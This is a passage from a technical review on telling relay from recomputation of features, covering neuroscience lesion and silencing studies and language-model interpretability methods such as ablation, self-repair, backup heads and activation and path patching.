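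The ganglion cells still responded selectively to direction, with about the same tuning as before, but for a shorter time. Starburst cells release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter. When motion is in a ganglion cell's preferred direction, the excitation arrives first and the cell can fire. When motion is in the opposite direction, the two arrive together and largely cancel. The ganglion cells can therefore compute direction from the timing of signals whose strength does not depend on direction. Killing the starburst cells removes both their own direction signal and the two transmitters, so it could not have revealed this second mechanism.

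### Silencing V1 and LM for 150 milliseconds

Experimenters can rarely disrupt a single feature through its own gene or cell type, so they often have to silence a whole area. Silencing it briefly can at least show when the target depends on the source. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer studied V1 and the lateromedial area (LM), the mouse counterpart of V2. Mice viewed one of two gratings for half a second and licked a spout for a reward if it was the right one. On some trials, light silenced one area for 150 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from the other. The silencing began at one of eight times, about 65 milliseconds apart.

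| | V1 silenced, LM recorded | LM silenced, V1 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 278 | 242 |
| Affected in at least one window | 54.9% | 46.9% |
| Median change in firing rate | −33% | +4% |
| Decoding of the grating from the recorded area | Worse throughout | Worse only early on |

The decoder's failure in LM is hard to interpret, because LM had also lost a third of its typical firing. The suppression was stronger in LM neurons that distinguished the two gratings well, which suggests that V1 supplies more than general excitation. The effect of silencing LM on V1 is easier to interpret, because V1's average activity stayed about the same, yet early in the response V1 carried less readable information about which grating was on the screen.

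To see whether the influence changed over time, Javadzadeh and Hofer treated the target's activity in each window as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They then found the direction that best separated trials with silencing from trials without it. This direction is a causal counterpart of a communication subspace because it describes activity that depends on the source, rather than activity that only varies with it.

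The direction changed quickly. For V1's influence on LM, the similarity between the directions at two times declined as the times got further apart, with a time constant of about 120 milliseconds (the time for roughly 63% of the decline). LM's influence on V1 had the same time constant for the unrewarded grating, but one of only about 15 milliseconds for the rewarded grating. Successive windows were 65 milliseconds apart, so the shorter value shows only that most of the similarity was gone by the next window.

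The overall strength of the influence stayed constant, and the areas' own activity patterns changed much more slowly than the directions of the influence. Those directions also changed faster in the real data than in a simulation where silencing had a fixed effect on each neuron. A neuron might therefore depend on the other area at one moment and not 100 milliseconds later. Cooling an area for 15 minutes would average over these changes. The effects may also have travelled through other structures, such as the thalamus, because the method doesn't isolate the direct fibres between the two areas.

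### Loss of drive and effects at a distance

A source can be necessary for a feature without carrying any information about it. Let f be a feature, 0 or 1, that the target computes without the source. The source supplies only a constant drive d, and the target's threshold is θ:

B = ReLU(f + d − θ)

| | d | θ | B when f = 0 | B when f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source just silenced | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
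| After the target lowers its threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Silencing the source makes the feature f disappear from the target, as it would if the source relayed f. Neurons tend to adjust their excitability when their input changes, and here that adjustment alone restores f. If f had come from the silenced source, a lower firing threshold could have restored the target's firing but not f.

Silencing one area can also disturb others. *Separation of bimodal fMRI responses in mouse somatosensory areas* reports that silencing V1 for 20 seconds lowered the brain-imaging signal in higher visual areas, the visual thalamus and the superior colliculus. This matters most when a second route to the target area passes through one of the disturbed areas. For example, the higher visual area AL receives input from LP, a part of the thalamus. *Visual intracortical and transthalamic pathways carry distinct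 information to cortical areas* reports that when V1 was silenced, the LP endings in AL responded about a third less strongly to images. A change in AL after V1 is silenced could therefore come from losing V1's direct input or from weaker input through LP.

Silencing one area can change responses in another even when the silenced area comes later in the computation. Huang and colleagues cooled a high-level area of the cat's visual cortex that processes shape, and recorded from area 19, a lower-level area. Direction selectivity changed substantially in 12 of 28 neurons. Those neurons could not have received their basic direction signal from an area that processes their own output, so the cooling must have removed feedback that modifies that signal.

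Finding no effect can be just as misleading. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements through their own connections to the brainstem. *Methods matter* reports that permanent damage to either one alone causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. This resembles the either-route network, in which removing one source leaves B intact.

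Substitute cells can also become active almost at once. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. When researchers silenced the 6% of cells in one region of the hippocampus that had been active in that place, other cells that had been quiet became active.

### Acute and lasting inactivation

Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared brief silencing with permanent lesions of the same brain areas. Temporarily inactivating motor cortex in rats severely disrupted a learned movement sequence, and doing the same to a region called Nif in zebra finches disrupted their songs. But both skills recovered spontaneously after permanent lesions.

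In the finches, the researchers traced the discrepancy to HVC, a song-control region that receives input from Nif. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC's activity. After a lesion, both HVC's activity and the song returned to normal within days. The simplest reading is that HVC needs excitation from Nif but not instructions for the song, as in the last row of the table above. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* cites this case as a behavioural deficit caused by an indirect effect on a downstream area.

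The two methods' results differ less than this suggests, because the lesions also had an early effect. Neurocritic (2015), in *This week in neuroblunders optogenetics*, quotes the finding that some of the first songs after the lesions "were severely degraded". Most of the difference comes from when the researchers measured the behaviour.

Other neuroscientists read the results as a caution about interpretation rather than a reason to return to lesions. In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Giulio Tononi said the work explicitly showed, as one could have suspected, that acutely manipulating one part of the brain can have effects at a distance. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the difference, since the brain works on several time scales and any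 one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

Recovery is also ambiguous, because the brain may have found a new way to produce the behavior. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches in which researchers permanently silenced many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. Song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to its original form, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. Recovery within days and without practice, as after the Nif lesions, is better evidence that the lost area never supplied the content.

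Lifelong disruptions leave the most time for such changes. A mouse with the *Frmd7* mutation grows up without a horizontal direction signal from the retina, which might change how its cortex develops. Experience affects direction selectivity in some animals. Roy, Christie and colleagues (2018), in *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, review experiments on ferrets. Ferrets lack direction selectivity when their eyes first open, and they never acquire it if they spend the next two weeks in the dark. Three to six hours of moving images are enough to produce it in young ferrets that have not yet seen anything.

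To test whether abnormal development caused the effect in the mutants, Rasmussen and colleagues also used a toxin to kill starburst cells in adult mice. The share of RL cells that preferred fast posterior motion fell by about a third, compared with 39% in the mutants. Abnormal development is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the effect, though the adult brain still had some time to adjust after the toxin.

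### Lesions of a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the reasoning behind lesion studies on a system whose wiring engineers know completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

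Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that aren't specific to any game.

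A chip doesn't develop, recover or adjust its thresholds, so none of these can explain the error. The lesions correctly identified the transistors each game needs, but they couldn't show what signal a transistor carries or where that signal came from. To learn that, the experimenter would have to leave the transistor working and change the bit passing through it.

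## Ablating the earlier copy in a network

In an artificial network, researchers can avoid much of the ambiguity of lesion studies because they can remove one feature from an early layer, leave the component that produced it running, and read every later activation exactly. The ablation replaces part of an activation with a value unrelated to the current input, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. If a later feature disappears, it depended on what the ablation removed. A surviving feature is harder to interpret, because language models often partly compensate for the damage within the same run, much as brains can after a lesion.

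### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Suppose an attention head writes 5 units along some direction, plus or minus 1 depending on the input. Only the variation carries information about the input, but zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later components may rely on. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason.

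They used mean ablation instead, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant. In the task described earlier, GPT-2 Small should name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. Every such sentence repeats one name, so averaging over these sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

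Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from a run on another input, often a random one. The component produces this replacement value on some input, but the value may contain the feature by chance, so researchers average the results over many draws.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all create combinations of activations that no input produces. They can also change the length of the residual stream vector, which changes the normalization that later components apply. Rushing and Nanda measured this change in length in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right prediction. Zero ablation shortened the vector on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

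Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the three methods on one scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the feature, and let a and a′ be an activation's values on them. If m is the midpoint of a and a′, replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two inputs, and −1 gives it the other input's value. If a neuron has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, setting it to zero on a true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the activation past its value for a false statement instead of removing the signal as intended. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 when the two inputs have similar activations, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

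### Choosing what to remove and what to measure

To remove a feature with direction d, scaled to length 1, researchers replace the stream vector h with

h′ = h − (d·h)·d + c·d

where c is the replacement value. This removes everything along d, whichever components wrote it, and leaves the perpendicular part of the stream intact. It comes closest to changing the earlier copy while keeping the ingredients fixed, but overlapping features still suffer. If an ingredient's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with d, zeroing d removes 0.3², or 9%, of what a reader aligned with the ingredient receives from it.

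Ablating a whole component, such as an attention head, removes every feature it writes but leaves copies written by other components. Skipping a whole layer removes everything the layer adds at every token position, which may include the information needed to compute the feature as well as the feature itself. The feature could then disappear from later layers even if the network normally recomputes it there.

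The ablation should also come after the early layer has written the feature and before any later component reads it. Some researchers instead remove a direction at every layer. If the later feature uses the same direction, this deletes the later feature in all four example networks, so the result doesn't show where the feature came from.

Most of the experiments below measure the model's output, but relay is a question about the later feature. If the output depends on both A and B, removing A can change the prediction even if the network recomputes B perfectly. B may also disappear while another feature keeps the prediction the same. As with injected noise, the best measure is what the later layer itself writes, because removing the early copy can lower the stream's total along the feature's direction even if no later layer used that copy.

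### Removing A from the four example networks

When x1 = x2 = 1, A and B are both 1 in all four networks. If we set A to 0 just before the later layer reads it, the ingredients still give ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1.

| Network | Rule for B | B normally | B with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A | 1 | 0 |
| Recompute | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Either-route | The larger of the two | 1 | 1 |
| Both-routes | The product of the two | 1 | 0 |

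Ablating the earlier copy is the first intervention that splits the networks into groups, but it can't separate relay from both-routes or recompute from either-route. If B falls to 0, the earlier copy was necessary on this input, but the ingredients may have been too. If B stays at 1, the copy was unnecessary on this input, but the later layer may still read it.

Mean ablation on this input sorts the networks into the same two groups. The average of A over the four inputs is 1/4, so B falls to 1/4 in the relay and both-routes networks and stays at 1 in the others. On the remaining inputs, A is already 0, so zero ablation does nothing. The injected noise described earlier could separate all four networks because it also raised A where the feature was absent. To separate the networks within each group using large changes, a researcher has to change the ingredients while holding A fixed.

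### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair is a change in later components that makes up for part of what an ablation removed. Wang and colleagues discovered it while mapping the heads that GPT-2 Small uses to name Mary. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The researchers measured performance as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. This difference averaged 3.56, and removing all three name movers lowered it by only 5%.

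Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that had a large effect on the output after the removal, and called the top eight "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

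McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model whose training did not use dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time with values from 15 other prompts. They distinguished two effects of an ablation:

- The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its normal value.
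- The total effect is the change when later components can respond.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage can spread. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

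Rushing and Nanda tested whether this also happens on ordinary text and for single heads. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens and computed

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in other model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction.

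The results cast doubt on the common practice of ranking components by how much ablating them harms the model. They are weaker evidence about whether information is relayed, because these studies measured logits. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the features that an ablated layer would have provided.

### Three causes of self-repair

Normalization can restore part of a logit without any component responding. Let S and S′ be the numbers by which the final normalization divides the stream before and after an ablation. If no later component changes its output, then as Rushing and Nanda derive,

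change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, and the difference of 0.29 counts as self-repair. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also show this self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they consider rough. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to normalization in their experiments, where they reversed a neuron's signal instead of removing a head, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

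A second cause is that later components stop erasing. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one adds −0.7x in response, their joint contribution is 0.3x. Removing the first also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that does this. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 detects the prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the task with John and Mary, this head and a similar one reduce the logit of the correct name because the name movers are predicting it. Once the name movers are removed, the two heads have little to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads.

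Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for an ablation by erasing less. Rushing and Nanda found that after they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Lastly, some components contribute much more after others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, using their own prompts, and the difference between the names' logits fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

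Only the third of these causes could involve a second copy of the lost feature. Rescaling the stream strengthens all surviving features, and a component that stops erasing leaves more of what other components wrote. An answer that survives the ablation is therefore poor evidence of recomputation until a researcher has ruled out the other two causes.

The backup heads seem to be a real second route. They can copy "Mary" from where the name appears in the sentence, without the name movers' output. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too. Both sets of heads may so respond to the same earlier signal, with the name movers usually acting first. For the name at the last position, this resembles the either-route network. Wang and colleagues use two identical circuits joined by OR to illustrate how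 a researcher can find one route and overlook the other.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for name mover 9.9 increased as researchers fine-tuned a model on this task.

### Holding later components at their normal values

When a feature survives an ablation, the second route may have been in use all along or may have become active only in response to the ablation. To distinguish these cases, researchers repeat the ablation while holding the suspected components at the values they had in the intact run. If the feature still survives, the normal activity of those components was enough. The feature disappears if it had survived only because those components responded to the ablation.

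The test separates two networks that the ablation alone could not. In the either-route network described earlier, a main neuron reads A and a backup neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − A − 1). On the input (1,1), the neurons contribute these amounts to B:

| Neuron | Normally | With A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | 1 | 1 |
| Either-route, main | 1 | 0 |
| Either-route, backup | 0 | 1 |

We set A to 0 again, but now also hold a second neuron fixed in each network. In the recompute network, we hold the recompute neuron at 1, and B stays at 1. In the either-route network, we hold the backup neuron at 0, and B falls to 0.

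However, the test's result depends on how a network implements its rule. With r = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), a two-layer circuit could compute the larger of A and r as r + ReLU(A − r). Since r is already 1 in the intact run, B would survive the freeze just as it does in the recompute network.

Gong and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 Small. After removing the name movers, they held the eight known backup heads at their outputs from the intact network, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 increase in the heads' contribution, perhaps because other components responded to the freeze. Holding eight random heads changed the result by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37, so the comparison is noisy.

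They also developed a way to find backup heads without knowing in advance which heads they were. For each head, they measured how much more its removal changed the output when the name movers were already gone. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. With normalization frozen as well, the 94% rose to 98%, so rescaling can't explain the result. Holding the eight heads that this method ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90.

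Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup in the intact model can have the same activations and derivatives as an irrelevant component, and the same lack of effect when removed alone. The weights might still distinguish the two, as they do for the backup neuron in the table. The method was less accurate for repair in other circuits. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12.

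### A response that was there all along

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair doesn't involve dormant components switching on. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

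Within the normal range of the signal, the contributions instead followed straight lines. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope. As the signal weakened, support for the verdict increased in 52 of these and decreased in 16. Some of the 52 contributed against the verdict in the intact models, so weakening the signal only reduced that negative contribution. In the circuit for naming Mary, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven compensated.

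A straight line doesn't rule out a component that is inactive in normal runs. On the input (1,1), the backup neuron in the either-route network computes ReLU(1 − A). As A falls from 1 to 1/2 to 0, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1/2 to 1. These points lie on a straight line, even though the neuron contributes nothing in the intact network, where A is 1. Only raising A above 1 would reveal its threshold. The evidence of opposition in the intact models is therefore more convincing than the lines. It supports Ahmad and colleagues on their own task, where they chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

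Whole layers also often partly oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, independent random vectors would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern was absent early in training and developed as training went on.

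To test whether the second layer responds to the first, the researchers scaled the first layer's contribution before the second layer read it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the opposition, and reducing it weakened it. When they removed the contribution completely, many second layers instead wrote in the direction it would have had, most strongly early in the network. These layers may have been supplying some of the missing content from the ingredients, as the backup neuron does. But a cosine between whole vectors doesn't identify any feature, and Patrawala and colleagues warn that complete removal creates states that never occur in normal use.

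Patrawala and colleagues also examined which parts of the first layer's contribution the second layer reversed. Some directions had a response close to −1, so the second layer cancelled almost all of any small addition along them. Others had a response near 0.5, which strengthens the addition. The near-total cancellation is evidence against the view, discussed earlier, that layers can rarely delete a feature exactly. But Heimersheim and Turner based that view largely on GPT2-XL, and GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition. Cancellation also means that an early copy of relayed information may last for only one layer, so an ablation one layer later could miss it.

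### Skipping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, but most deletions and swaps away from the two ends did limited damage, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

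From this pattern and other measurements, they propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and deletions do great damage |
| Feature engineering | Build features from context | Probes for word meaning improve, but predictions remain uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
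| Residual sharpening | Remove unhelpful candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become common |

The models are robust to deleting a middle layer, so it is unlikely that later layers relay every feature through a strict chain, which the deletion would break. But passive relay would produce the same robustness, because a feature that layer 5 wrote into the stream is still there after layer 10 is deleted. So would recomputation, or several layers each writing part of a feature. The order of the layers seems to matter less in the middle, which limits how many features there can depend on the layer immediately before.

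In contrast to these measurements of the output, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how skipping one layer changes what each later layer writes. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten mathematics problems from GSM8K. If w is a later layer's normal contribution and w̄ its contribution after the skip, the score is

|w − w̄| / |w|

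The researchers took the largest score over all tokens and prompts to catch dependences that matter only occasionally. Skipping layers in the first half changed later contributions much more than skipping layers in the second half, even though layers in both halves were about equally important for the current prediction. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, most layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and computes few results that later tokens reuse.

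Kim and Lim found that layers in trained models depend heavily on their neighbours, but their averages over a whole network can hide a difference between its halves. The weak dependence among late layers is also compatible with extensive relay. Twenty late layers could all read the same feature from the first half, or each could derive it separately from the same earlier information, and in either case they might depend little on each other. Skipping the early layer that wrote the feature wouldn't distinguish relay from recomputation, because that layer may also have written some of the information needed to recompute it.

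Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a model solves problems in steps, each using the result of the one before. If it did, later steps should need information at later layers. In examples run through Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an uninformative average and measured the effect on the answer. For an arithmetic question, all tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps did not stay important any longer than the others. Harder problems did not lead to more use of later layers either.

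Other work finds some exceptions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested models on stories about family relationships. Pretrained models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relationships was longer, and the evidence for this was clearer in fine-tuned models. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models make better use of their depth when researchers gradually add layers to the middle during training.

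Of these tests, the one that comes closest to testing relay directly removes one layer's contribution only from the input of a single later layer. The change can't spread through the layers in between, so any effect comes from the later layer reading that contribution directly. Csordás and colleagues found scattered pairs of layers with strong direct effects, some of them far apart.

Even in this test, a low score for a pair doesn't rule out relay of a particular feature. If a feature makes up 1% of the squared length of what a later layer writes, removing it entirely changes that layer's contribution by only 10% of its length, since √0.01 is 0.1. A high score is also ambiguous, because the later layer may have read either the finished feature or only the information needed to compute it.

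## Patching the earlier feature and the input separately

Ablation can show that a later feature depends on something in an earlier layer, but not whether its value comes from the finished feature there. To test that, researchers replace the earlier copy's value with one the network produced on another input and check whether the later feature changes to match. They can also change the input the feature is computed from while holding the earlier copy fixed.

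### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a model completes with "Rome" and "Paris":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP layer's output, with the saved value.
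3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other activations.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark. Both are in English and ask for a location, so the patch preserves that information, whereas zero ablation would remove it too. A patch can therefore locate only information that differs between the prompts.

Denoising copies an activation from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the normal one, to test whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If a component computes A AND B, noising either input breaks the result, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If it computes A OR B, denoising either input restores the result, but noising only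 one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure a patch's effect by the difference between two logits, because each component adds to it roughly independently of the others. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Accuracy misses any change that doesn't alter the top answer. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest measuring something inside the model, such as the strength of a dictionary feature, which is better for questions about relay.

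### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the cause is the input x, the intermediate variable is the earlier copy a = f(x), and the outcome is the later feature B = g(a, x). When the input changes from x to x′,

total effect = g(f(x′), x′) − g(f(x), x)

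indirect effect = g(f(x′), x) − g(f(x), x)

direct effect = g(f(x), x′) − g(f(x), x)

The indirect effect is the answer to the first counterfactual question, because only the copy changes. The direct effect is the answer to the second, because the ingredients change and the copy keeps its old value. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through the copy, so it may still pass through many other components.

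For the four example networks, let the input change from (0,1) to (1,1):

| Network | Total effect | Indirect effect (A becomes 1, bits stay at 0,1) | Direct effect (bits become 1,1, A stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recompute | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either-route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both-routes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is different, so these two interventions identify all four networks. The last column repeats the ablation from the previous section, which sets A to 0 while both bits are 1. The column before it adds the result of setting A to 1 on the input (0,1). B is then 1 in the relay and either-route networks and 0 in the other two.

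The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only in the relay and recompute networks. They add up to 2 in the either-route network, since each route is enough alone, and to 0 in the both-routes network, since both routes are needed. Reporting only the percentage of an effect that a component mediates would hide this. If the change is reversed, from (1,1) to (0,1), the either-route network has no direct or indirect effect, while the both-routes network has full direct and indirect effects.

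Patching real networks often gives fractional results. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + A − 1)/2 from the section on weights gives 1/2 in both tests, as does a network that averages A and the recomputed value. The two differ if A is set to 1 on the input (0,0), where the neuron gives 0 and the average gives 1/2. Repeating the patches on several inputs is therefore worthwhile.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to one route between two components. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example where this is needed to distinguish two circuits. In the first, component A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads A and amplifies the result. Patching whole components can give the same result for both circuits, but patching the direct route from A to C has an effect only in the second.

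To map the circuit that produces the name Mary, Wang and colleagues ran the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its value from another prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original output. They recorded what the receiving component would have computed in that run. In a final run on the original prompt, they set the receiver to the recorded value and let everything after it recompute.

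They did not freeze the MLP layers or the normalization, so a route they counted as direct could pass through an MLP that had read the signal and written it again. To separate passive relay from refresh, one has to freeze the MLP layers as well.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes. Take two layers, f₀ and f₁, with skip connections, and give every occurrence of the input its own label:

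y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The input reaches the output y by four routes. Replacing only x₃, the copy of the input on the route through both layers, changes that route without affecting the other three. If y stays the same, the second layer doesn't use what the first layer wrote.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads this way, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The account says that an induction head gets the identity of the token it copies directly from that token's embedding. They fed an unrelated text through every other route into the head's value channel. This explained 64.1% of the heads' effect, where 100% means that the loss on every token matched the original model's. The figure rose to 86.2% when they also restored the routes in which a first-layer head reads the same token and writes it again. The induction heads evidently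 use these rewritten copies of the token's identity as well as the original, even though the original is still in the residual stream.

A map of the weights like Wang's can suggest which routes to test first.

### The test in a trained transformer

Suppose that probes or dictionaries have found a feature at layers 5 and 20. Let x and x′ be two inputs on which it differs, and let a and a′ be its values along the direction d just after layer 5. The full test has four parts:

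- **Patch only the earlier feature.** Run the model on x and add (a′ − a)·d to the stream just after layer 5.
- **Patch only the ingredients.** Run the model on x′ and put the old value back by adding (a − a′)·d at the same place. Everything else in the stream then comes from x′.
- **Freeze the components between.** Repeat both patches with layers 6 to 19 held at the outputs they had before the patch. For the first patch those are the outputs on x, and for the second, the outputs on x with the stream from x′ put in after layer 5 only where layer 20 reads it.
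- **Read the later feature.** Record what layer 20 itself writes along the later direction.

If layer 20 follows the earlier copy even with the middle layers frozen, it reads that copy directly, which is passive relay. If it follows the copy only when the middle layers can respond, at least one of them passes the change on, as in a refresh. Similarly, if a later feature follows the ingredients only when the middle layers can respond, a middle layer does the recomputation.

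Suppose layer 20 writes a feature with value 0 on x and 8 on x′. If patching only the earlier feature gives 6 and patching only the input gives 2, most of the feature's value comes from the earlier copy. If each patch gives 8, either source is enough.

### An intermediate result and its operands

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) separately patched an intermediate result and the numbers used to compute it. The problems have two steps, b = d₁ ± d₂ and then a = k ± b, all with single-digit values. When a language model has to give a immediately, it might compute b early and carry it to the end of the prompt, or derive the answer from the operands only when needed.

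Shalev Merin took problems that the model had answered correctly and replaced the whole residual stream, at every layer, with states from a partner problem at the five token positions between b's equation and the token before the answer. If those positions had carried b, the model should have combined the original problem's k with the partner's b. It did so in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at an operand's own token changed the answer as predicted in 88 to 90%.

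The model therefore doesn't carry b by itself through those five positions. It could still have computed b at the equation and read it from there when answering, which would be relay over a longer distance. The five positions may also carry a weak early version of the final answer. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer 8% of the time, mostly because of the "=" sign just before the answer.

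When the model writes out its steps, the intermediate result is clearly relayed. Qwen2.5-7B writes "b = 5, a = 6", and patching only the directions for b at its written digit changed a in 81% of pairs. Shalev Merin considers this result close to guaranteed because the model can read the written digit, and used it to check that the method works.

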